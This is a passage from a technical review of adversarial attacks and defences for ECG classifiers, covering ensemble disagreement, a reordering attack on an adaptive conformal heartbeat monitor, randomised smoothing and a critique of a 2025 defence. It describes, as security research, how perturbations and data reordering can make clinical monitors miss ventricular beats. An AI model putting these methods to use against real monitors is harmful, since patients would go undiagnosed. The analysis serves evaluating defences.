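Using this score under PGD, Xin Chen and colleagues report 83.0% for CASLCNet and 47.0% for NSR on CPSC2018. But they averaged over perturbations up to 0.1, while Ma and Liang had stopped at 0.01 because larger perturbations were visible. Over Ma and Liang's range, the published accuracies give 85.0% for CASLCNet and 79.7% for NSR. This reduces CASLCNet's lead from 36 points to about 5, and the remaining lead is based on PGD results that tests with MI-FGSM have shown to be too high.

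The 47.0% also follows exactly from the accuracies that Ma and Liang published in 2021, so it is a new summary of old results, not a retest of NSR. Other teams don't appear to have retested CASLCNet or adversarial distillation training either.

### Networks that learn different features

In *Decorrelative Network Architecture for Robust Electrocardiogram Classification* (journal version 2024), Wiedeman and Wang tried to keep perturbations that fool one network from fooling others. They trained three networks to do the same task using different features, then averaged their probabilities. Ideally, one perturbation would rarely fool all three, and disagreement among them would be a sign that something was wrong.

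They used two methods to make the networks differ. The first, decorrelation, compares the features in the last layer before the output. A linear regression tries to predict one network's features from another's, and training penalises success:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + 0.2\,\log\frac{SS_{\text{total}}}{SS_{\text{res}}}.$$

$SS_{\text{total}}$ is the variation in the features, and $SS_{\text{res}}$ is the part that the regression can't explain. The logarithm is 2.3 if the regression explains 90% of the variation, 0.7 if it explains 50%, and 0 if it explains none. The team trained the networks one after another, so each new network only had to differ from the finished ones. This added about 10 minutes to a training time of nearly six hours.

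The second method splits the signal by frequency. One network receives the whole ECG, and each of the others receives a different part of its frequencies.

The measure of doubt is the entropy $H$ of the averaged probabilities minus the average entropy of the individual ones:

$$I = H\Big(\tfrac13\sum_k f_k(x)\Big) - \tfrac13\sum_k H\big(f_k(x)\big).$$

Suppose there are two classes and three networks give the first one probabilities of 95%, 95% and 5%. The entropy of their average prediction is 0.65 and the average of their entropies is 0.20, so $I$ is 0.45. If all three give 50%, $I$ is zero because their predictions are the same, even though each is uncertain. $I$ is also zero if a perturbation makes all three give the same high probability to the wrong class, so it doesn't reveal that attack.

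### Better at doubting than at resisting

Wiedeman and Wang attacked the ensembles with 20 steps of PGD or SAP, aiming each step at a different network in turn. The table gives accuracy in percent. The budgets of 10 and 50 use the same units as Han and colleagues' budgets, while the CPSC2018 signals range from −1 to 1.

| Ensemble | PhysioNet 2017, clean | PGD, 10 | SAP, 10 | PGD, 50 | SAP, 50 | CPSC2018, clean | PGD, 0.025 |
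|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.8 | 66.8 | 68.9 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 80.3 | 33.0 |
| Decorrelated and split by frequency | 85.6 | 59.0 | 67.1 | 5.6 | 3.9 | 80.3 | 24.4 |
| Adversarially trained | 83.4 | 78.6 | 79.5 | 53.3 | 59.2 | 58.4 | 40.4 |
| Decorrelated and adversarially trained | 80.1 | 76.8 | 77.4 | 58.6 | 62.4 | 58.1 | 45.9 |

Combining decorrelation with frequency splitting did not make the ensemble harder to fool. At the smallest perturbation budget, the ensemble was less accurate than three ordinary networks. Adversarial training gave much better protection, but it lowered clean accuracy on CPSC2018 by 22 points. Ma and Liang had found that clean accuracy on that dataset rose slightly with training perturbations of 0.01 and fell by 6 points with 0.05, so the loss depends on more than the budget.

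Wiedeman and Wang suggest that even an ordinary ensemble is harder to fool than a single network, because Han and colleagues' attack succeeded 74% of the time, while their own left the ensemble with an error rate of only 33%. The two figures have different denominators, and the 33% was measured under PGD and includes recordings that the ensemble got wrong without an attack. Under SAP, the ensemble's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 68.9%, a loss of about 18% of its correct answers. That is still far below 74%, but part of the difference may come from the attack, which had fewer steps and had to divide them among three networks.

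The combined method did improve the warning signal. Wiedeman and Wang scaled the disagreement so that it ran from about 0 to 1 on the training data. Under PGD with a budget of 50, the average doubt about wrong answers was 0.68 for the combined ensemble, 0.23 for the adversarially trained one and 0.16 for the ordinary one. (The paper reports these as areas under a curve, which come to the same thing.)

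At a budget of 10, the combined ensemble's average doubt was only 0.42 under PGD and 0.32 under SAP. To be a useful warning, doubt must also be low when the answer is right, so Wiedeman and Wang measured how often an ensemble was either right and certain or wrong and uncertain, averaged over all possible thresholds for doubt. At a budget of 10, the adversarially trained ensemble scored 75%, the ordinary one 66% and the combined one 63%. The combined ensemble scored highest only at budgets of 50 and above, where it was wrong about nearly every recording and mostly uncertain.

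### How many recordings a person would have to read

Wiedeman and Wang simulated a clinic in which the ensemble classifies the recordings it is most certain about and clinicians read the rest. They assumed that the clinicians are always correct. They tested this arrangement on a clean dataset and on a mixed one in which half the recordings were perturbed. For PhysioNet 2017, 25% of the recordings in the mixed dataset had perturbations of 10, 15% had perturbations of 50 and 10% had perturbations of 75.

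They plotted the errors that remained at every possible referral rate but did not set an acceptable error rate, so there is no single number of cases to refer. To catch every error, clinicians must read at least as many recordings as the ensemble gets wrong, even if its uncertainty scores rank every error above every correct result. The table gives this minimum per 100 recordings under PGD attack, calculated from the accuracies.

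| Ensemble | PhysioNet 2017, clean | PhysioNet 2017, half attacked | CPSC2018, clean | CPSC2018, half attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16 | 41 | 20 | 50 |
| Decorrelated and split by frequency | 14 | 42 | 20 | 52 |
| Adversarially trained | 17 | 28 | 42 | 57 |

The real numbers would be higher, because the ensemble sometimes gives a wrong answer with high confidence and a correct one with low confidence. On both half-attacked datasets, the combined ensemble left fewer errors overall than the ordinary one, although it made slightly more to begin with, so its uncertainty was a better guide to which answers were wrong. But even without an attack, a clinic would still have to read at least 14 of every 100 recordings, which is a lot when they come from consumer watches.

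The attack also was not designed to keep the three networks in agreement. An adaptive attack would seek a perturbation that leads all three to the same wrong class, so the clinic would have no reason to refer the recording. Nobody else appears to have tested this ensemble that way. Yang and colleagues, who trained on borderline recordings, cite Wiedeman and Wang's work but did not retest the ensemble.

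### ConformalShift: changing the threshold for doubt

Some monitors that refer uncertain cases adjust their referral threshold as doctors confirm or correct earlier results. Vashagh and Vashagh (2026) showed in *ConformalShift* that an attacker can manipulate this adjustment without altering any ECG, by changing only the order in which genuine heartbeats and their confirmed diagnoses reach the monitor.

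The monitor uses conformal prediction, a method that returns every plausible label instead of just the most likely one. If the classifier thinks a heartbeat is probably normal but possibly ventricular, the monitor can return both labels, so the abnormal beat isn't lost. It includes class $c$ whenever

$$1 - p_c \le q_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the classifier's probability for that class and $q_c$ the class's current threshold. When a doctor confirms a ventricular beat that the monitor had left out, the ventricular threshold rises by 0.072. When the monitor had included it, the threshold falls by 0.008. One miss therefore outweighs nine successes. The threshold also drifts slowly back towards its starting value of 0.92.

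This makes the current threshold depend on which confirmations have already arrived. If confirmation of a miss comes a few heartbeats late, the threshold is too low in the meantime. In one example from MIT-BIH, the classifier gave a ventricular beat a 9.4% probability of being ventricular. With the confirmations in their normal order, the minimum probability for listing a beat as possibly ventricular would have been 4.1%. Reordering them raised the minimum to 12.0%, so the monitor no longer listed the beat as possibly ventricular.

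Vashagh and Vashagh tested two classifiers made of decision trees. Without an attack, the monitor recovered 63% to 77% of the ventricular beats that the classifiers had missed. The attack targeted some of the recovered beats. The last column gives the average result of random orders under the same limits.

| Dataset | Classifier | Recovered beats lost again | With random reordering |
|---|---|---|---|
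| MIT-BIH | Extra Trees | 4 of 6 | 4.4% |
| MIT-BIH | HistGradientBoosting | 6 of 10 | 12.0% |
| INCART | Extra Trees | 5 of 15 | 5.0% |
| INCART | HistGradientBoosting | 5 of 15 | 4.5% |

The MIT-BIH recordings in the table were not used to design the attack, and INCART is a separate dataset from St Petersburg. The samples are so small that a result of 4 out of 6 has a 95% interval of 30% to 90%. But the chosen orders did much better than random ones in all four tests, so the effect is probably real.

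The attacker needs extensive knowledge and control. Vashagh and Vashagh assumed full knowledge of the monitor and replayed stored recordings whose correct diagnoses were already known. In a hospital, the attacker would have to hold back data in transit and predict which beats doctors would later confirm as ventricular. The permitted delay also matters. When they let each heartbeat move by at most four places instead of eight, the attack on Extra Trees succeeded for 1 of 6 beats on MIT-BIH and 4 of 15 on INCART.

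None of the trained defences in this section would prevent the attack, because the classifier receives genuine ECGs and gives the same outputs as before. A signature on each heartbeat's data wouldn't reveal the attack either, unless it also covered the time or position in the sequence. Vashagh and Vashagh suggest authenticated timestamps, rejecting late feedback, and limiting sudden changes in the threshold, but they tested none of these. A fixed threshold would remove this weakness, but the monitor couldn't adapt to a patient whose heartbeats differ from those in the training data.

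## How a claim of robustness should be tested: a 2025 defence examined

In December 2025, the team that developed SCAR published its own defence, *Causal Physiological Representation Learning* (CPR). It is designed to make an ECG network rely on the heartbeat and ignore the rest of the trace. Jia and Liao write that CPR "matches the certified robustness of Randomized Smoothing", a method with a mathematical guarantee, while running the network only once per recording, but their results don't support this claim.

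### Two encoders and a mask

Jia and Liao assume that every ECG combines waves that carry the signs of disease with a background of noise and artefacts. In CPR, a content encoder turns a recording $x$ into a code $z_c$ for the waves, a style encoder turns it into a code $z_s$ for the background, and a decoder $D$ rebuilds the recording from the two codes. A mask $M$ is 1 for samples from the P wave to the T wave (the P-QRS-T complex) and 0 between beats. Jia and Liao don't explain how to compute the mask.

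Training minimises the reconstruction error

$$\lVert (x - D(z_c, z_s)) \odot M \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\, \lVert (x - D(0, z_s)) \odot (1-M) \rVert_2^2,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies sample by sample. The first term asks both codes together to reproduce the waves. The second asks the style code alone to reproduce the stretches between beats.

Training also penalises three other things:

- overlap between the two codes
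- a change in the content code when the decoder combines it with another recording's style code and the content encoder reads the result
- a change in the content code when a single gradient step perturbs the recording

The last penalty is a form of adversarial training that takes little computation. Jia and Liao reject full adversarial training as too computationally demanding, but they report no training times for any method.

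### Six methods under one attack

The researchers trained an 18-layer ResNet on eight of PTB-XL's ten parts and tested it on another. They attacked it with SAP, the smooth perturbation from Han and colleagues.

| Method | F1, clean | F1 under SAP | AUC under SAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.796 | 0.532 ± 0.059 | 0.687 |
| Median smoothing | 0.796 | 0.541 ± 0.055 | 0.695 |
| "CardioDefense" | 0.801 | 0.384 ± 0.024 | 0.629 |
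| Randomised smoothing | 0.802 | 0.632 ± 0.037 | 0.764 |
| CPR | 0.793 | 0.632 ± 0.022 | 0.774 |
| Training on SAP | 0.795 | 0.712 ± 0.013 | 0.856 |

Median smoothing replaces each sample with the median of its neighbours. This removes spikes but hardly changes a perturbation that is already smooth, which probably explains why the smoothing barely helped.

Training on SAP gave the best results and barely reduced performance on clean signals. It had an advantage because the test used the same attack, but anyone recommending CPR still has to justify an F1 score 0.08 lower.

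The attack looks weak, since the network kept two thirds of its F1 score without any defence. In Ma and Liang's tests on CPSC2018, SAP did far less damage to an undefended network than PGD did at the same budget. Jia and Liao report no PGD results for CPR and don't state the budget behind the scores in the table. A stronger attack might well show differences between methods that tie here.

### What randomised smoothing guarantees

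Despite its name, randomised smoothing doesn't smooth the ECG. It adds random noise to many copies of the recording, runs the network on each copy and takes a vote. If $f$ is the original network, the new classifier is

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I),$$

where $\eta$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ at every sample.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker can move the recording without changing the winner. If the winning class receives a share $p$ of the votes, no perturbation with an L2 norm below

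$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change it. $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point below which a share $p$ of a standard normal distribution lies, so it is 0 for a 50% share, 1.28 for 90% and 2.33 for 99%. The formula is exact for two classes and a safe underestimate for more.

The proof looks for the network that would lose votes fastest. A perturbation $\delta$ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies in one direction, and the most vulnerable network turns out to have a flat decision boundary at right angles to that direction. Its winning share falls to

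$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\Big).$$

If the initial share is 90%, a perturbation half as long as $R$ can lower it to 74%, and one of length $R$ can lower it to 50%. Every other network with the same initial share keeps at least as large a share under perturbations of the same length.

Suppose that $\sigma$ is 0.1 mV and the winning share is 90%. The certified radius is then $0.1 \times 1.28 = 0.128$ mV. A twelve-lead PTB-XL recording at 100 Hz has 12,000 values, so an attacker who changes them all equally gets

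$$\frac{0.128}{\sqrt{12{,}000}} \approx 0.0012 \text{ mV},$$

or about 1.2 µV each. That is roughly an eighth of the 10 µV that Han and colleagues allowed. The same radius covers a much taller change if the attacker concentrates it. It would allow 37 µV across one 120 ms ST segment in a single lead, which contains only 12 values.

In practice, nobody can compute $p$ exactly. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) sets out the usual procedure, adapted from Cohen and colleagues:

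1. Run the network on a few noisy copies and note the most common class.
2. Run it on many new copies and count the votes for that class.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on the class's true share.
4. If the bound is above 50%, use it as $p$ and certify the radius. Otherwise, give no answer.

If the model assigns 900 of 1,000 copies to the class, the bound at 99.9% confidence is about 87%, and the radius shrinks from 0.128 to about 0.11 mV. Even if it assigned all of 100,000 copies to the same class, the radius would be only 0.38 mV, or 3.5 µV per value. To certify 10 µV at every value, $\sigma$ would have to rise to almost 0.3 mV, the height of a large T wave, and the model would still have to assign all 100,000 copies to the same class.

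A higher sampling rate doesn't necessarily weaken the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images tolerate more noise at each pixel before people can no longer recognise the content. An ECG sampled at 500 Hz should likewise tolerate more noise per sample than one sampled at 100 Hz, because neighbouring samples contain much of the same information.

More noise generally lowers clean accuracy, though. On ImageNet photographs, the version of the method that certified 49% of images at a radius of 0.5 had a clean accuracy of 67%. At a radius of 3, the best version certified 12% and had a clean accuracy of 44%.

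### Why equal scores don't mean equal guarantees

The 0.632 for randomised smoothing is its F1 score under SAP, not a measure of certified robustness. Jia and Liao don't report the noise level, a certified radius or the share of recordings that the method could certify, so there is no certified result for CPR to match.

An attack gives an upper bound on a model's worst-case accuracy, and certificates give a lower bound. Suppose, as an invented example, that two models each classify 63 of 100 recordings correctly under SAP. One uses randomised smoothing and has certificates for 40 of those recordings that cover every perturbation within the budget. No attack within the budget can reduce its accuracy below 40%, so its worst-case accuracy is between 40% and 63%. The other model has no certificates, so its worst-case accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 63%.

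### The proof leaves a route through the background

Jia and Liao offer a proof that the best content encoder in CPR ignores any perturbation that lies entirely outside the mask. But their own test uses SAP, which changes the waves as well as the stretches between them, so the proof wouldn't cover that attack even if it is correct.

The proof also treats the encoder as linear, while the real one is a deep network. In the linear version, each input sample has a weight. Jia and Liao argue that the loss ignores reconstruction errors outside the mask, so it has no effect on the weights for background samples. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, then shrinks those weights to zero.

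The mistake is that a background sample can help to reconstruct a sample inside the mask. Take two neighbouring samples on either side of the mask's edge, $x_1$ inside and $x_2$ outside, and suppose that they are always equal in the training data. The encoder computes

$$z = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$$

and should reproduce $x_1$. Any two weights that add up to 1 will do this perfectly. Weight decay favours the pair with the smallest sum of squares, which is 0.5 and 0.5, over 1 and 0. If an attacker now raises only the background sample by 10 µV, the code changes by 5 µV. The penalty that was meant to remove the background's influence has created it.

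A real encoder might still learn to ignore most of the background. Researchers could test this by perturbing only the stretches between beats and measuring how much the content code changes.

### An ablation that doesn't single out the cause

An ablation removes parts of a method to see which ones matter. Jia and Liao tested four variants:

| Variant | F1, clean | F1 under SAP |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet with the mask | 0.772 | 0.533 |
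| Simple separation into two codes | 0.793 | 0.608 |
| CPR without the consistency constraints | 0.800 | 0.273 |
| Full CPR | 0.797 | 0.613 |

The full model scored 0.632 in the main comparison but 0.613 in the ablation. This gap is smaller than the reported variation of 0.022, so the ablation may come from a single run. If so, the 0.005 difference between full CPR and the simple separation is far too small to show that the additional parts help.

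The mask alone did not improve on the undefended network's 0.532. If this variant hides everything between the beats, perturbing the waves is enough to cause the whole loss, which would undermine the theory that networks fail because they rely on the background. CPR without the consistency constraints did much worse than no defence. Jia and Liao take this as evidence that the constraints are important, but the simple separation apparently worked without them.

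### Two baselines that are hard to find

A comparison with earlier defences is only useful if readers can check those defences. *CPR* credits median smoothing to a 2020 conference paper by Sun and colleagues, and CardioDefense to a 2021 journal article by Ahmed, Huda and Rajan. Searches for both titles in December 2026 found neither paper. They may exist under other titles, but *CPR*'s reference list also gives the wrong title and venue for the well-known study by Han and colleagues.

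This hardly matters for median smoothing, because anyone can program a median filter. It matters more for CardioDefense. A defence of that name exists as the later version of *Defending Against Adversarial Attack in ECG Classification with Adversarial Distillation Training*, but it trains a network on perturbed recordings, whereas Jia and Liao describe CardioDefense as a denoiser. Their 0.384 is therefore not evidence against the existing method, which did best of all the defences in its own team's tests.

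### Tests that a defence should pass

| Test | What to do | What Jia and Liao report for CPR |
|---|---|---|
| Strong attack | Show that the attack defeats an undefended network | F1 without a defence fell only to 0.532 |
| Adaptive attack | Design an attack for this defence and compute it on the finished model | None |
| Several budgets | Enlarge the perturbation until the model fails | A chart for CPR and the undefended network |
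| Black-box check | Attack without gradients, at the same perturbation size | None |
| Separate patients | Keep each person's recordings in one part of the data | Passed, through PTB-XL's standard division |
| Other datasets | Repeat the attack on recordings from elsewhere | One further dataset |

Testing at several budgets helps prevent researchers from choosing a single perturbation size that favours the defence. Ma and Liang preferred PGD and SAP to some other attacks partly because the experimenter can set the budget and so plot performance across the whole range. Jia and Liao's chart covers budgets from 0 to 0.10 and shows that CPR withstands larger attacks than the undefended network. The chart omits randomised smoothing and training on SAP, which would be the two most useful comparisons.

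### Attacks built for the defence

An attacker who knows how CPR works could perturb only the waves, not the background, and search for the change that makes the content code resemble that of a recording with a different diagnosis. SAP maximises the network's classification loss and doesn't use CPR's structure. Jia and Liao also don't state whether they computed new perturbations for each defended network. Computing new ones made a difference of up to 35 percentage points for the defences that Shao and colleagues retested.

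*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed how much adaptive attacks matter. It examined nine image defences from a leading machine learning conference, all supposed to withstand attackers with full access. Seven relied on hiding the gradients that attacks such as PGD follow. New attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially.

Suppose an ECG program rounds every voltage to the nearest 50 µV before passing the signal to the network. Nearly every tiny change to the input disappears in the rounding, so the gradient is zero and gives PGD no direction in which to change the signal. The attacker can instead run the program normally, rounding included, and then compute the gradient as if the rounding had left the signal unchanged. This gradient is slightly wrong at each step but good enough over many steps.

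Testing a defence that uses randomness requires a different attack. The noise in randomised smoothing makes each gradient unreliable, so the attacker averages the gradients from many random draws before every step. If Jia and Liao didn't do this, their score for randomised smoothing is also too high.

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of hidden gradients:

- A one-step attack does more damage than an iterative one.
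- A black-box attack does more damage than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on size still fails on some inputs.
- Random sampling finds perturbations that a gradient attack misses.
- A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.

The absence of these five signs doesn't prove that a defence is sound, because some defences hide their gradients without showing any of them. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test, particularly for networks with built-in random noise.

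### An ECG network with no usable gradient

In *Accurate and adversarially robust classification of medical images and ECG time-series* (2020), Zhibo Yang, Yanan Yang and colleagues built a network in which each hidden unit outputs only the sign of its input. A small change to the ECG usually flips no signs, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Ordinary training needs gradients, so the team instead made small adjustments to randomly chosen weights and kept those that reduced the error. They trained 100 of these networks and combined their predictions by vote.

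Shao and colleagues describe this network as "immune to traditional white-box attacks", which is true in the narrow sense that PGD can't find a direction to follow. But the label-only attack HopSkipJump did find perturbations that fooled the network. The table gives the average L2 size of these perturbations for heartbeats of 187 samples.

| Model | Clean accuracy, PTB | Clean accuracy, MIT-BIH | Perturbation, PTB | Perturbation, MIT-BIH |
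|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign network, version 1 | 91.1% | 96.4% | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Sign network, version 2 | 93.3% | 96.6% | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| Convolutional networks | 99.6% | 99.9% | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Random forest | 97.6% | 97.5% | 0.14 | 0.27 |

The two versions differ only in the loss used for training. If a scaled height of 1 corresponds to 1 mV, the average perturbation that fooled version 2 on MIT-BIH was about 29 µV per sample, compared with about 16 µV for the convolutional networks. Version 2 of the sign network was therefore somewhat harder to fool than the convolutional networks on MIT-BIH, but not on PTB. These averages are rough because Yang and colleagues attacked only 37 PTB and 21 MIT-BIH heartbeats. An attacker with the weights might need even smaller perturbations, because they could replace each sign function with a smooth curve when computing gradients, much as with the rounding.

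### A black-box result that looks better than it is

*ECG-ATK-GAN* (Hossain, Kamran and colleagues, 2021) trains a classifier on heartbeats perturbed by six attacks. On MIT-BIH, it reports accuracy of 98.4% under PGD and 71.9% under HopSkipJump. This gap resembles the second warning sign.

The real gap is larger. The classifier labelled about 96% of all beats correctly under PGD but only 44% under HopSkipJump, as calculated from the share of each class that it recognised. The published accuracy seems to be an average over four yes-or-no questions, one for each class. If the classifier labels a normal beat as ventricular, it gets the "normal" and "ventricular" questions wrong but the other two right, so a wrong diagnosis still scores 50%.

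Even so, the gap doesn't prove that the classifier hides its gradients. HopSkipJump has no fixed limit on perturbation size, and Hossain and colleagues attribute the poor result to the heavy noise in the perturbed beats. A fair check would count only perturbations within the PGD limit. The team also seems to have created the perturbed test beats before it trained the final classifier. HopSkipJump keeps only signals that fool the model it queries, so a score of 44% makes more sense if the perturbations came from another model or an earlier version.

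### New patients and other hospitals

Heartbeats from one person look alike, so if some of a patient's beats are in the training data and others are in the test data, a network can do well partly by recognising the patient. It may also classify these familiar beats with a wider margin, which would make them harder to attack than beats from someone new.

*Interpatient ECG Heartbeat Classification with an Adversarial Convolutional Neural Network* describes a way to reduce this dependence. A second network is trained to identify the patient from the encoder's output, and the encoder is trained to prevent this. "Adversarial" here refers to the contest between the two networks, not to perturbed ECGs. A model trained this way still needs testing on new patients. Hossain and colleagues split the MIT-BIH beats 80/20 and don't mention keeping each patient's beats on one side of the split.

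Jia and Liao also tested their PTB-XL networks on Chapman-Shaoxing without retraining. Under SAP, CPR had an F1 score of 0.437 and the undefended network 0.392, a lead of 0.045, which is less than half of CPR's lead on PTB-XL. The change of dataset lowered CPR's score more than the attack did. Its clean score fell from 0.793 on PTB-XL to 0.541 on Chapman-Shaoxing, while SAP on PTB-XL reduced it only to 0.632.

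### Why tolerance of ordinary noise is a different property

Movement, loose electrodes and muscle activity routinely disturb ECGs, and training on such noise helps networks classify noisy recordings. Venton, Harris and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of convolutional neural networks to physiological electrocardiogram noise*, converted 2,678 ECGs into images and classified them as AF, ST depression or normal. The F1 score of a network trained on clean ECGs fell by up to 0.18 when they added recorded noise. When the training data contained the same noise, the score stayed within 0.05 of the clean result.

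In *TolerantECG*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2025) trained a foundation model on about 800,000 ECGs. During training, one copy of the network received heavily disturbed recordings and learned to produce the same output as another copy that received cleaner ones. The noise had between one and ten times the power of the heart signal. On PTB-XL's full set of 71 labels, the fine-tuned model's AUC was 0.915 for the original recordings and 0.912 for noisy ones. The test added noise to only some of the leads, so the model could often rely on the others.

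This noise is far larger than most adversarial perturbations. If an ECG has a standard deviation of 0.2 mV, as estimated earlier, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.63 mV, which is 20 to 63 times the 10 µV budget. Even so, a network that withstands this noise may not withstand an adversarial perturbation of 10 µV.

The randomised smoothing example shows why a network that tolerates random noise may not withstand a computed perturbation. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 mV at 12,000 values has an L2 norm of about 11 mV. Yet if a network gives the right answer for 90% of such noisy copies, its smoothed version is guaranteed to withstand only perturbations with an L2 norm below 0.128 mV, about 85 times smaller. The gap is due to direction, as with the aligned and random changes in the background section. Noise typically moves the signal by only 0.1 mV in the direction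 that most affects the network's output, less than a computed perturbation of 0.128 mV does.

Nguyen and colleagues didn't test their model against adversarial attacks and don't claim that it would resist them. Their code is public, so another team could compute perturbations through the fine-tuned network and repeat the test at several budgets.
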